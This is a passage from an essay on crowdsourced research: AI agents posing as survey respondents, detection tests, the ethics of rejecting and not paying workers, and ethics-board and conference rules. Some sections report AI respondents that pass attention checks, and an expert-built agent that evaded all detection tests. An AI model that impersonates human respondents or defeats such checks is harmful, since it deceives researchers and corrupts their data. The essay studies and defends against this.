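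Language models have since made good writing weak evidence that a worker was careful. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models for a text-summarising task, based on workers' keystrokes and software that detects machine-written text. The task was easy to hand to a language model and the estimate is now three years old, but the behaviour has spread. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended survey questions. If workers providing preference data let a chatbot choose the better answer, the researcher gets a model's judgement instead of a person's.

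Asking people not to use AI helps only partly. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study by Veselovsky and colleagues in which up to 24% of workers used a language model even after researchers asked them not to. In Rilla and colleagues' own pilot on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Some left obvious traces of AI use, such as a remark that they did not experience confusion as humans do. But copying or pasting doesn't prove AI use, since a person might paste their own draft or copy a word to look it up, so the 45% is better read as a high estimate of suspected AI use than as a measurement.

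Commercial detectors of AI-written text are weak grounds for accusing anyone. Rilla and colleagues point out that the companies don't disclose how their detectors work and can't guarantee that they recognise text from new models. They also cite evidence that people's spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT's release, so an honest participant may use phrases that a detector flags as AI-written.

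### Fully automated respondents

Software that completes a whole survey is a different problem from a person who gets help with one answer. In a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the political scientist Westwood built an AI respondent and tested it on his own survey questions. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials and gave consistent answers, such as higher rents for people with higher incomes. Attentive people fail such checks more often than that, so a perfect score no longer suggests that a respondent is human. Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026), in *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, explain that researchers designed the older checks to catch inattention and misunderstanding, which language models rarely show.

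Westwood showed that this was possible but did not show that it was common. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent on a real platform must also maintain a believable account over time and avoid the platform's own monitoring, and that he never tested this. They also object that he withheld his code, so nobody can check the results. The journal rejected their reply. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in reassuring researchers, but the distinction they draw is sound.

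Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that, in a study funded by Prolific, the company's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. In an earlier trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Because it flagged so few of the 4,800, its false-alarm rate in ordinary use can't be much above 1%. Its miss rate is less certain, because the trial covered only five AI systems, one of them Prolific's own. Westwood noted that outsiders can't test the tool.

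The flagged responses were also worse than what chatbots produce, with low consistency and poor comprehension. The researchers concluded that the responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts.

Surveys run outside crowdsourcing platforms are more exposed to automated responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that its organisers shared through social media and professional networks in September 2025. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the organisers suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

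### What still works in 2026

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave a survey with 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several AI agents, and to respondents from seven online sources. Five tests worked, in that fewer than 2% of the in-person group failed each one but more than 40% of the ordinary commercial agents did. The other seven did not reliably separate people from agents. Almost all people and agents passed some of them, and more than 16% of the in-person group failed the rest.

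The five checks cover how the respondent typed, whether it showed abilities few humans have, whether it followed instructions that people could not see, and how a commercial bot filter scored it. None of them depends on AI being less capable than people. The researchers counted a response as possible AI if it failed any check.

| Source | Respondents | Flagged as possible AI |
|---|---|---|
| Verified humans, in person | 211 | 2.4% |
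| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

If 2.4% of honest people fail the check and every agent does, then about 5 of the 12 participants flagged on Prolific were honest, compared with 1 or 2 of the 41 on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's failure rate was not statistically different from that of the in-person group, so even the estimate that the other 7 were agents is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues add that people online may fail because they look up answers or paste text, which supervised participants had little chance to do. The share of flagged participants who were honest could therefore be higher on every platform.

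Undetected AI can also change a study's conclusions. Participants rated how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, and the average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk, compared with 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Some of the removed responses may have come from real people who use AI and see nothing wrong with it, so filtering can also discard an opinion the survey was meant to measure.

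Commercial agents working alone failed at least one of the five tests every time, even with extended instructions based on Westwood's. So did six agents built by independent experts who had not seen the survey. Detection fell to 67% for one commercial agent when a person helped it. A seventh expert, who knew the tests in full and could practise on them, built an agent that the researchers never caught. Secrecy therefore matters, and Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests. The seventh expert's agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. Using it would lose money at present, but this protection will weaken if AI models become cheaper to run.

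Stronger defences also burden honest people. Anders and colleagues warn that blocking copy and paste can shut out participants who rely on assistive technology, and that tracking mouse movements or demanding identity documents raises privacy concerns. Northeastern University's *Guidance* (2026) for its researchers cautions that thresholds meant to catch fraud can reject real participants. It recommends separating almost certainly fraudulent responses, such as duplicates or those with impossible completion times, from merely suspicious ones, and documenting the evidence for each decision.

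## Should work that fails a quality check go unpaid?

A researcher who finds a careless submission has to decide whether to use the data and whether to pay the worker. The researcher can always exclude the answers and still pay, whereas rejecting the submission withholds the fee and damages the worker's record. Official guidance often ties both decisions to a failed check. Benbunan-Fich (2023), in *To pay or not to pay?*, searched the ethics-board websites of 146 research-intensive US universities. Only 13 set out conditions for paying crowd workers, and 11 of those said that poor work, such as submissions that failed attention checks, would go unpaid.

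Researchers usually run quality checks to protect their findings. That justifies excluding careless answers from the dataset, but refusing to pay for them needs a separate justification. Once those answers are excluded, the results are the same whether or not the researcher paid for them.

### What a rejection costs the worker

The fee is often the smaller loss. On Mechanical Turk, each rejection also lowered the approval rate that decided which tasks a worker could take. With *a* approved tasks and *r* rejected ones, the rate is a / (a + r). To meet a required rate *t*, a worker therefore needs

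a ≥ r × t / (1 − t)

Under a 99% rule, t / (1 − t) is 99. Each rejection takes 99 approvals to outweigh, and five take 495.

| Rejections | Approvals needed for 95% | For 98% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 49 | 99 |
| 5 | 95 | 245 | 495 |
| 57 | 1,083 | 2,793 | 5,643 |

These totals include approvals the worker already has. Under a 99% rule, a worker with 10,000 approvals could have 101 rejections and still qualify, while someone with 500 could have only five. The protection for newcomers only delayed the effect of rejections. A worker with eight rejections among their first 99 submissions still had an official rate of 100%, which dropped to 92% on the hundredth.

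The last row of the table comes from a real case. In Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023), a worker recalled that one requester had rejected all of their roughly 57 tasks. This lowered their approval rate to 96%, and they expected to need 5,000 more tasks to get back to 99%. If those were the only rejections, the worker had 1,368 approvals and needed another 4,275. About ten earlier rejections would explain the gap between the two figures. At 140 seconds per task, the pace Kummerfeld assumed for qualification labour, 4,275 tasks take about 166 hours.

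Requirements this strict were common. *Exploring the Relationship Between Parental Trauma, Parenting Style, and Children's Medical Treatment Adherence*, a health study run on Mechanical Turk, accepted only workers with a 99% approval rate and at least 500 completed tasks. A worker with 550 approvals and six rejections, a rate of 98.9%, would have been excluded. When Huang and colleagues asked workers what rate was reasonable to require, the median answer was 98% and the average was 93.6%. They recommended 98%, which halves the number of approvals needed to make up for a rejection.

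Prolific also penalises participants for rejections and removes those who collect too many, so a mistaken rejection can contribute to someone losing access to all work on the platform.

### The case for refusing payment

One argument for rejection is that it deters fraud. Xia interviewed 17 scholars and 15 ethics-board directors and analysts in the United States, who disagreed about rejection. Xia discusses a possible "Tragedy of the Commons", in which each researcher avoids complaints by paying for careless work, but everyone loses because the workers keep high approval rates and move on to the next study.

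*Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* concluded that Mechanical Turk's approval rating no longer worked as a quality control. Researchers who approved poor work may be part of the reason, though the trade in worker accounts could have had the same effect.

Withholding the fee is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose someone clicks through a ten-minute, $2.50 survey in two minutes. If the researcher always pays, that person earns $75 an hour. If the researcher rejects anyone who fails both of two checks, and careless people do so 49% of the time, the person still averages about $38 an hour. The damage to the worker's record is a stronger deterrent, because an account with half its work rejected soon qualifies for very few tasks. But a cheat who can buy another account escapes that penalty, while an honest worker with one account and years of good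 work can't.

Refusing payment also protects the budget, which leaves more money for honest workers, but the amount saved depends on the check. In the earlier example of 1,000 respondents, 100 of them careless, suppose each is paid $2.50. Rejecting everyone who fails a single check saves $265, including $90 withheld from 36 honest people. Rejecting only those who fail both of two independent checks saves about $126, including less than $4 withheld from honest people. More than 60% of the extra money saved by the single-check rule was therefore earned by honest workers.

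Under the two-check rule, not paying rejected respondents would save about 5% of the total fees, or 13 cents for each accepted person. If 400 of the 1,000 respondents were careless, the savings would be about $490, or 61 cents for each accepted person. The budget argument for withholding pay is therefore fairly weak on a well-vetted platform, but it becomes serious when many respondents are careless.

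The simplest argument for not paying is that nobody owes money for work that was never done. Under Amazon's agreement, Mechanical Turk workers promised to work competently, to use their own judgement and not to use bots. Someone who filled a text box with gibberish broke that promise, and it is hard to see why the requester would owe them anything.

The argument for withholding pay is weaker when someone did the work but did it badly. An employee who does poor work one afternoon still gets paid, and the employer can train or dismiss them. Independent contractors carry more of the risk, but they can usually negotiate the price and fix their mistakes, and crowd workers generally could do neither.

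### The case against

When a researcher relies on a single quality check, a third or more of the workers who fail it may be honest. That would matter less if someone neutral reviewed the decision, but the person who judges the work also saves money by rejecting it.

*Are all "research fields" equal?* contrasts this with a university laboratory, where researchers hardly ever "reject" a participant for inattention and have a duty to answer complaints. Mechanical Turk workers had no legal recourse against a rejection. Requesters did not have to answer workers' messages, and ethics boards had little power over researchers who ignored them.

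Benbunan-Fich replies that workers choose their tasks and can consult reviews of requesters. Huang and colleagues' survey partly supports this: 36% of workers said a requester's approval rate influenced whether they started a task, and 40% said it influenced their effort. A bad reputation therefore hurts a requester somewhat. But reviews only warn other workers, and the worker who writes one still isn't paid for the rejected work.

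Mechanical Turk also let requesters keep work they had rejected, whereas a shopper who refuses to pay for a faulty table has to give it back. Johnston, Silberman and Woodcock write in *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* that some requesters declined to pay for work they then used. Poor quality cannot justify this, since work good enough to use is good enough to pay for. Researchers should therefore delete rejected submissions from the dataset, or reverse the rejection if they find the work useful after all.

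The remaining objection is that research ethics lets participants leave a study at any time without penalty, and losing the whole fee for leaving may feel like a penalty. This right also protects people who decline particular questions, which a careless researcher might mistake for low effort, though it does not directly protect someone who stays and answers at random.

### People who quit halfway

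Benbunan-Fich argues that researchers need not pay people who drop out voluntarily, provided the study pays fairly and describes the work honestly. The argument depends on when a participant earns the money. Under US research rules, leaving a study must involve "no penalty or loss of benefits" to which the person is already entitled. If people become entitled to the fee only by finishing, those who quit give up a future gain but lose nothing they already had.

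Benbunan-Fich also rejects the claim that an all-or-nothing fee coerces people to stay, because coercion requires a threat and the researcher is only making an offer. Quitting also did not lower a worker's approval rate on Mechanical Turk, because the rate counted only submitted work. It did affect a separate measure of abandoned tasks, but few researchers used that measure to select workers.

The paper considers three ways of paying people who leave:

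- A flat fee for starting is simple, but it overpays people who leave at once and underpays those who leave near the end.
- Payment for time is fairer, but it lets people leave the page open to earn more.
- Payment for progress, such as a quarter of the fee for each quarter of the survey, is harder to abuse but requires the researcher to build in stopping points.

Benbunan-Fich concludes that all three schemes for paying people who drop out would encourage quitting and leave less money for those who finish. Their costs vary a lot. The paper cites Zhou and Fishbach, who had drop-out rates of 20 to 30% on Mechanical Turk despite paying fairly. At a 25% drop-out rate, a study that needs 1,000 complete responses loses about 333 people. If the study pays $2.50 per complete response, giving each person who drops out a flat 25 cents adds $83 to a $2,500 budget, or about 3%. Paying them in proportion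 to the work they completed adds about $417, or 17%, if they leave halfway on average. A small flat fee is affordable unless it attracts many people who never meant to finish.

As Benbunan-Fich acknowledges, an all-or-nothing fee also encourages the carelessness that quality checks are supposed to catch. A bored participant eight minutes into a ten-minute survey gets nothing for leaving honestly and $2.50 for clicking randomly to the end. That is a good practical reason to pay something for partial work, whether or not participants are entitled to it.

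### Survey respondents and labellers

The arguments for withholding payment apply more easily to labelling than to surveys. A survey respondent is the subject of the research. The researcher wants to know what the person thinks, so no answer to a question about AI risk is wrong, and respondents may refuse to answer. Except in cases of outright fraud, the researcher is paying for the person's time, and a disappointing answer is still a result of the study.

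A labeller supplies a product, and the requester can write a standard, show examples and ask for corrections, so it is more reasonable to make payment depend on meeting the standard. But in AI safety work the standard is often vague. If Bai and colleagues had rejected every comparison on which a worker disagreed with the researchers, they would have refused to pay for more than a third of the work and taught the workers to guess the researchers' opinions. Payment should depend on accuracy only where the instructions determine the answer.

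Labellers also risk more from a single requester. A survey respondent can usually get only one rejection per survey, whereas a labeller may submit hundreds of tasks before learning that the requester disliked the first. The better remedy is to check work early and stop offering tasks to people who do them badly, much as Bai and colleagues did.

Another option is to make only part of the payment depend on a check. In *Translating episodic future thinking manipulations for clinical use*, workers earned $5 if they made a reasonable attempt to follow the instructions, submitted a valid completion code and were in the United States. They earned another $2 if they also passed at least one attention check. An honest worker who failed the checks by mistake would have lost $2, but their record would not have been affected.

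### Telling workers the conditions

*Rationale and Study Checklist for Ethical Rejection of Participants* (Agley, Mumaw and Johnson, 2024), by an associate professor and two directors of ethics boards, proposes a compromise that would let researchers reject poor work while protecting workers from unfair consequences. *Ethical Approaches to Obtain High-Quality Crowdsourced Data* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes four of the recommendations.

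1. *Tell participants before they start that the researcher may reject their work.* This costs nothing and lets cautious workers avoid the study.
2. *Put the quality checks early.* Someone who fails in the first minute has lost about 25 cents' worth of time at $15 an hour, compared with $2.50 at the end of a ten-minute survey. Early checks can't catch people who lose concentration later, but a researcher can add a late check and use it only to exclude data.
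3. *Tell the ethics board exactly who will go unpaid.* Researchers might write, for example, that they will pay only people who pass the checks and finish the study. The board can then object before anyone loses money, although it may not be able to tell whether a particular check is any good.
4. *Reject clearly fraudulent claims.* The example is someone who fails a check, leaves the study and then submits a false completion form. Here the evidence is strong, because the researcher is not relying on the failed check alone.

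*Warning Crowdsourced Study Participants About Possible Consequences for Inattentive Participation*, by Agley and Mumaw, responds to a 2024 trial of warnings about careless answers. In that trial, reading a warning did not reduce carelessness on any measure. Making people type out the warning improved some measures, but more people left before the survey began.

Agley and Mumaw reply that researchers should warn participants even if it does nothing for the data. US guidance on informed consent asks researchers to explain when a participant would receive partial payment or none. The guidance does not formally cover many online surveys, but boards often apply its principles to them anyway. A good warning, they suggest, has four parts:

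- The study contains checks on eligibility or data quality.
- A stated consequence follows from failing one, such as the survey ending.
- The participant should then do something specific, such as returning the task.
- A participant who submits the task anyway will have it rejected.

The warning in the trial threatened unspecified "additional penalties". Agley and Mumaw advise against this kind of language, because people can't consent to a penalty that nobody has described. Under their own version, a worker can return the task, losing the fee but keeping a clean record. The notice does not make the check accurate, though, and an honest person who fails it still loses the fee.

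### The campaign against mass rejections

Turkopticon began as a site where workers reviewed requesters. According to *Operating an employer reputation system*, its founders designed it after workers complained in 2008 of low pay, slow pay, poor communication and arbitrary rejections. It later became a worker-led organisation, and found that mass rejections were workers' biggest complaint, as they had been ten years earlier.

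A mass rejection is a requester's refusal of all or most of a worker's submissions. According to *Managed by code*, workers usually see this as bad faith, since it is very unlikely that everyone did bad work. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed 437 workers' comments about Amazon's participation agreement and traced unfair rejections to badly designed tasks, unclear instructions and technical errors, as well as malicious requesters. The worker with 57 rejections had been labelling images and did not know whether a blurry but recognisable tiger counted. They wrote to the requester several times and never got an answer.

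In early 2022, Turkopticon launched a petition to Amazon's Mechanical Turk managers that gathered more than 2,200 signatures in two months. Turkopticon's *Turkers demands to Mturk* lists two requests. The first is that Amazon limit how many rejections can affect a worker's approval rate when a requester rejects everything, for example to ten a day. The second is that Amazon work with the workers' forums on further solutions.

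The cap would have helped most if the requester had rejected all 57 tasks on the same day. Only ten would have counted, and the worker would have needed 990 approvals under a 99% rule instead of 5,643. If the requester had spread the rejections over six days, the cap would have made almost no difference. The worker would have lost the pay in either case. The cap would also have shielded cheats who submitted hundreds of junk tasks in a day, but ten rejections are still enough to shut a new account out of most well-paid work.

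Amazon did not agree. Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk* says the company referred the group to an article and repeated that it was "unable to mediate in disputes between Workers and Requesters". In a later post, *Mass rejections are still very real*, Turkopticon was still asking for protection and argued that anyone who loses income should at least be told why.

In Huang and colleagues' survey, 22.4% of workers also said a requester had unfairly rejected their work because they finished too fast. The figure reflects the workers' own judgement and doesn't show how often this happened to each of them. Since 41.5% said they padded their time on tasks with a minimum duration, rejecting fast workers penalises quick, honest people who don't know to do this. Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting anyone for speed unless the time is humanly impossible.

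### How faulty code rejected honest workers

Well-meaning researchers can cause mass rejections too. Seth had helped found a worker cooperative and campaigned for workplace democracy. In *How to be a bad boss on Mechanical Turk*, a 2012 blog post, he describes a survey he ran for four months. His code reviewed the submissions automatically, but he never tested it properly. He did not open the email account that workers were writing to until hundreds of messages had piled up.

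The code accepted 300 of about 850 submissions. Seth counted 122 wrongful rejections, about 22% of all rejections. Most of the other rejected submissions were incomplete, and he thought a few lines of code warning people before they submitted an unfinished survey could have prevented many of them. Each job took 5 to 20 minutes, so the 122 wrongful rejections amount to 10 to 41 hours of unpaid work.

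Seth fixed the code and worked with a friend to identify who should have been paid. He then sent the workers their money, an apology and a bonus. He still had to ask Amazon to reverse the rejections, because a bonus does not restore a worker's approval rate. Under a rule requiring 99% approval, it would have taken 12,078 approvals in total to offset the 122 rejections. Under the 30-day limit that AWS later described, a requester who discovered such a mistake after four months could not have reversed most of the rejections himself.

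### Prolific's rules

Prolific takes much of this decision away from the researcher. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* lists the acceptable and unacceptable reasons.

| Researchers may reject someone who | Researchers may not reject someone who |
|---|---|
| skipped crucial questions that the survey required them to answer | declined to answer demographic questions |
| failed one fair attention check in a study under five minutes, or more than one in a longer study | scored below the researcher's own accuracy threshold |
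| plainly made little effort when the instructions specified what was needed | took too long |
| finished more than three standard deviations faster than the mean | spent too little time on one page |
| clearly failed an authenticity check for AI-written answers | had technical problems that were not their fault, or submitted a wrong completion code |

The rule about accuracy thresholds shows the difference between exclusion and rejection most clearly. A researcher may exclude anyone who scored under 70% on a memory test, but still has to pay them. The rule for fast submissions often can't flag anyone, because completion times vary so much. When software flags an answer as inauthentic, Prolific tells researchers to read it in context, consider the participant's explanation and send uncertain cases to its support team.

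According to Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?*, a researcher can instead ask participants to *return*, or withdraw, a submission if they did not finish, failed a fair comprehension check twice or did not match the recruitment criteria. Participants who return a submission lose the reward but avoid a rejection. If participants don't respond to the request within seven days, the researcher can ask Prolific to return the submission for them.

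Returning work protects the participant's record but not their income, and someone who failed a confusing comprehension check may have spent several minutes on the study. Prolific only asks researchers to consider partial payment for people who had technical problems or completed some parts of a longer study. But it requires them to pay at least $0.14 to people excluded by a screening question. In the health study that required a 99% approval rate, people who were screened out received $0.05, which covers 12 seconds at $15 an hour.

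Prolific deliberately makes rejection inconvenient. Researchers must reject submissions one at a time, choose a reason and send the participant a message. Each study has a limit on rejections, and researchers who want to exceed it must show Prolific the questions, the answers and a screenshot of any attention check. Prolific automatically approves submissions after 21 days. Researchers can reverse a rejection if their account holds enough money to pay the participant, and Prolific may overturn invalid rejections itself. If Seth's survey had run on Prolific, his code could not have rejected 550 submissions unnoticed.

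CloudResearch also steps in at times. Moss, Litman and Robinson, in *Ethics and the Participant Experience*, describe a participant who complained about an unfair rejection in 2023. The company asked the researcher to check their records. It did not make an independent ruling, but it offered more than Amazon did.

### A procedure for researchers

Researchers can avoid most disputes before anyone does the main task. The following steps combine the recommendations above.

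1. **Run a paid pilot and reject nobody in it.** If several people who otherwise answered carefully miss the same check, the check is probably at fault.

2. **Use a paid qualification task for repeated work.** Huang and colleagues recommend this as a way to filter or train workers without rejecting much of the main task. A five-minute test at $15 an hour costs $1.25 per person, and those who fail it keep the money and a clean record.

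3. **Publish the criteria.** The listing and consent form should state which failures lead to non-payment, in terms specific enough for a worker to predict the result. Earlham IRB's *Online Subject Pool Ethical Guidelines* also requires researchers to give their full name and email address, along with an address for the ethics board.

4. **Have a person review every proposed rejection.** Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig, writing for CloudResearch, advise against rejecting anyone for a single failed check, and recommend considering repeated failures alongside other evidence. Even a small sample can reveal a broken system. If 22% of rejections are wrong, as in Seth's survey, the chance that 20 picked at random include no mistakes is under 1%.

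5. **Give the reason.** The message should identify the question and the answer that led to the rejection, so that the worker can correct a misunderstanding.

6. **Offer an appeal.** A colleague who did not make the original decision should handle it, and somebody has to read the inbox. The researcher should keep enough money in the account to reverse mistakes and finish before the platform's deadline.

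7. **Pay when in doubt.** Suppose a researcher considers wrongly rejecting an honest worker ten times as bad as paying a careless one, because of the harm to the worker's record. Rejection is then justified only if the chance that the worker is honest is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the earlier example, 34% of people who failed a single check were honest, so the researcher should pay them. Only 3% of those who failed two independent checks were honest, so rejection is defensible. But if some honest people refuse every check on principle, the figure rises to 31%, and the researcher should pay and exclude the data unless there is other evidence of fraud.

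## What do ethics boards, conferences and the law require?

A researcher who ignores the procedure above may still have to answer to an ethics board, a publisher or a court. Ethics boards protect research subjects and labour law mostly protects employees, so a crowd worker who is neither can lack both protections.

### When is a crowd worker a human subject?

In the United States, the federal regulation on human research, known as the Common Rule, applies to institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it. Under the rule, a human subject is a living person "about whom" a researcher does one of two things:

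- The researcher obtains information by interacting with the person, or by intervening in their situation, and then uses or analyses it.
- The researcher obtains, uses or generates private information that identifies the person.

Kaushik, Lipton and London argue in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that the word "about" should decide, in most cases, whether crowd workers are human subjects. The workers always supply information, but it may be about themselves or about something else.

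Survey respondents are clearly research participants, because a researcher who asks 1,000 people how much they worry about AI is using information about them to learn about a wider population. Workers are also participants in an experiment that randomly assigns them different instructions to see which produce better labels, because the researcher is studying their performance. Many such studies qualify for an exemption from full review, for example because the researcher records the answers without identifying the participants. But the researcher has to describe the study to the board, which decides whether it is exempt.

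Labellers usually supply information about something other than themselves. Kaushik and colleagues point out that researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody regards them as subjects of their own study. The classification should depend on the task and not on who performs it, so crowd workers and researchers who do the same labelling should either both count as human subjects or both count as members of the research team. Counting both as subjects would make almost everyone who works in a laboratory a human subject.

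This argument is strongest when the right label doesn't depend on who gives it, such as whether a word is a noun, and weaker when workers give opinions. Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, note that a worker's judgement of what counts as hate speech can indicate their politics, and that a story they write can reveal their interests and background. They cite guidance from the University of Washington, which generally treats asking people what they think of something as gathering information about them. Whittier College, by contrast, tells researchers that interviews about things, products or policies may not count. Loyola University asks only whether the researcher interacts with people and plans to publish. A study that asks workers to choose the better of two chatbot answers could therefore need review at one university but not another.

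Red teaming falls between surveys and labelling. Kaushik and colleagues discuss a 2020 project by Xu and others, who asked crowd workers to provoke unsafe replies from a chatbot and used the results to build a safer one. The workers were not obviously human subjects, since the data concerned the chatbot. But the researchers also created a scheme for classifying offensive language, and someone could use it to study which workers were inclined to which kinds of abuse. Ganguli and colleagues' transcripts were likewise mainly evidence about Anthropic's models, but the demographic details they collected and their reviewers' answers about how the work made them feel were information about people. A university team would probably have needed an ethics board's decision on that part.

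Identifiers can bring a study under the rule even when the task is impersonal. Mechanical Turk gave requesters a 14-character ID for each worker. Amazon used the same ID elsewhere on its sites, so a web search for it could turn up the worker's product reviews and sometimes their name. Shmueli and colleagues argue that collecting these IDs is enough to require an initial review, and recommend storing replacement codes that nobody can trace back to the workers. *Crowdsourcing Platforms*, guidance from Brigham Young University's ethics board, also classes the IDs as identifiable and tells researchers to avoid them unless they need them, for example to pay people. The marketplace has closed, but any IDs published with datasets are still in circulation.

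### How a study can avoid review

AI researchers often collect a large dataset first and decide on their research questions later. Kaushik and colleagues describe how this can remove ethical oversight even though the workers' experience stays the same.

Suppose one team pays workers to write thousands of sentences, analyses only the sentences, and publishes them with codes in place of the workers' names. It may not need review, because it has studied nothing about the workers. A second team then uses the codes to study how individual workers write. It may not need review either, because it never interacts with the workers and holds no identifiable information. A single team that did both steps would need review. In a real case, Geva and colleagues used published datasets to train models that predicted which worker had written a given text.

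Kaushik and colleagues propose closing this gap by adding the word "releases" to the Common Rule, so that it covers researchers who release information obtained from people as well as those who use, study or analyse it. This change would not stop a single team from dividing its work into two applications, so they also want boards to consider linked studies together. That is harder in AI than in drug trials, where researchers usually know their questions in advance. Under either proposal, the board would have to consider what the data could later reveal about the workers, as well as what the first team plans to do.

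### Why fair pay doesn't settle the matter

Shmueli and colleagues wrote their paper because many researchers in natural language processing (NLP) seemed to believe that paying at least the minimum wage met all their obligations. They examined 6,776 papers from three leading NLP conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found 703 that used crowd workers. Only 122 of these (17%) mentioned payment, and 14 (2%) mentioned an ethics board.

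Shmueli and colleagues list several harms that money doesn't prevent. Disturbing material can distress workers. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language data, found that people annotating broadcast news suffered irritation and nightmares related to the work, and it arranged activities to relieve the stress. Workers can also reveal sensitive facts about themselves without meaning to, and researchers can unknowingly recruit children or other vulnerable people. Tasks designed like games could encourage compulsive use. US rules allow a faster form of review for studies that pose no more than minimal risk, meaning the discomfort of daily life or routine tests. Shmueli and colleagues argue that repeatedly labelling hateful or violent text may exceed that threshold.

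Requiring ethics review for all crowd work could slow down university researchers while leaving companies unaffected, as Shmueli and colleagues acknowledge. They ask researchers to weigh the risks whether or not a board requires it. Kaushik and colleagues would rather protect workers who aren't research subjects through labour and workplace-safety rules. That division is reasonable in principle, but it gives independent contractors little protection because many of those rules don't cover them.

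### What researchers disclose

In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) measured how much AI researchers tell readers about the people they hire. "Data enrichment" is an industry term for labelling, judging or writing data. They searched papers accepted at two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, for terms such as "annotator" and "Mechanical Turk", then read the matches and found 271 that involved collecting new data from crowd workers. For comparison, they looked at papers in Springer's AI and psychology journals that used Mechanical Turk, and at papers from CHI, a conference on how people interact with computers. Hawkins worked at the AI company DeepMind during the study.

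| Where published | Papers | Ethics review | Pay | Consent | Worker demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–2022 | 128 | 5% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| NeurIPS, 2018–2021 | 143 | 10% | 24% | 8% | 9% |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–2021 | 275 | 11% | 22% | 11% | 25% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% | 74% | 41% | 62% |
| Springer psychology journals, 2021 | 268 | 72% | 65% | 72% | 90% |

Differences in the kind of work explain part of the gap. About 95% of the psychology papers studied people's behaviour, compared with 15% of the NeurIPS papers, and an AI team that only bought labels may not have needed a review. But even among papers that did study behaviour, 73% in psychology mentioned an ethics review, compared with 10 of 22 at NeurIPS and none of nine at ICLR. Some AI researchers may have obtained a review without mentioning it. The difference in legal status between labellers and research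 subjects also can't explain why three-quarters of the NeurIPS papers didn't report pay, since both get paid.

In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist with questions about the estimated hourly wage and the total spent on participants. The share of its crowdsourcing papers that disclosed pay rose from 4 of 34 to 26 of 48. ICLR introduced a general code of ethics in the same year, with no question about pay, and the share there stayed at 13%. In Springer's AI journals the share fell from 40% to 29%, so a general trend towards openness probably doesn't explain the rise at NeurIPS. The samples are small, but they suggest that researchers respond better to a specific question than to a principle. The NeurIPS checklist also had a question about ethics review, but the share of papers that disclosed it only rose from 18% to 19%.

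### What conferences ask for now

NeurIPS has since added a code of ethics that requires researchers who use crowdsourcing or contract work to pay at least the minimum hourly wage in the region where the work is done. They must also follow their institution's process for research on people or, if there is none, an informal equivalent such as a review by colleagues.

The guidance attached to the conference's 2025 checklist instead sets the pay rule as the minimum wage in the country of whoever collects the data. A US team paying Prolific's minimum of $8 an hour would satisfy the checklist but break the code whenever a worker lived in one of the 30 states with higher minimums. For a US team hiring in a country with very low wages, the checklist is stricter than the code. Researchers can meet both by paying whichever minimum is higher. Authors may answer "no" to a checklist question if they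 explain why.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, has a checklist with more questions and no minimum rate. It asks authors whether they:

- reported the full instructions and any warnings about risk;
- explained how they recruited and paid people, and whether the pay was adequate for where those people live;
- discussed how they obtained consent, including whether workers knew how the data would be used;
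- had approval or an exemption from an ethics board;
- reported basic demographic characteristics of the workers.

The pay question asks authors to defend their rate, so a team could report paying $3 an hour and argue that this was adequate. Reviewers then have to judge that argument, usually without knowing how long the tasks took.

### Companies without ethics boards

Most company research falls outside the Common Rule because the companies don't take federal research money. A company can therefore run a survey or a persuasion experiment that a university would have to submit for review. Conference rules apply to this work only if the company publishes it there, and much of the data that firms such as Mercor and Scale AI produce never appears in a paper.

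*Ethics Whitepaper* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), a guide to research on language models, advises any organisation without an ethics board to set one up. DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, created an internal committee for studies of human behaviour. The best-known published standards for data work come from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies. It issued recommendations on data enrichment in 2021, and DeepMind worked with it on a set of practices that the company published the next year. DeepMind's teams were to pay above the local living wage, run a pilot, choose suitable workers, give them tested instructions and keep in regular contact with them.

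A living wage is a stricter standard than the minimum wage in the NeurIPS code. But a company enforces its own standard, and outsiders can check it only if the company discloses what its contractors pay workers. Companies can also become less open, as Anthropic did between 2022 and 2026.

### Official guidance on withheld pay

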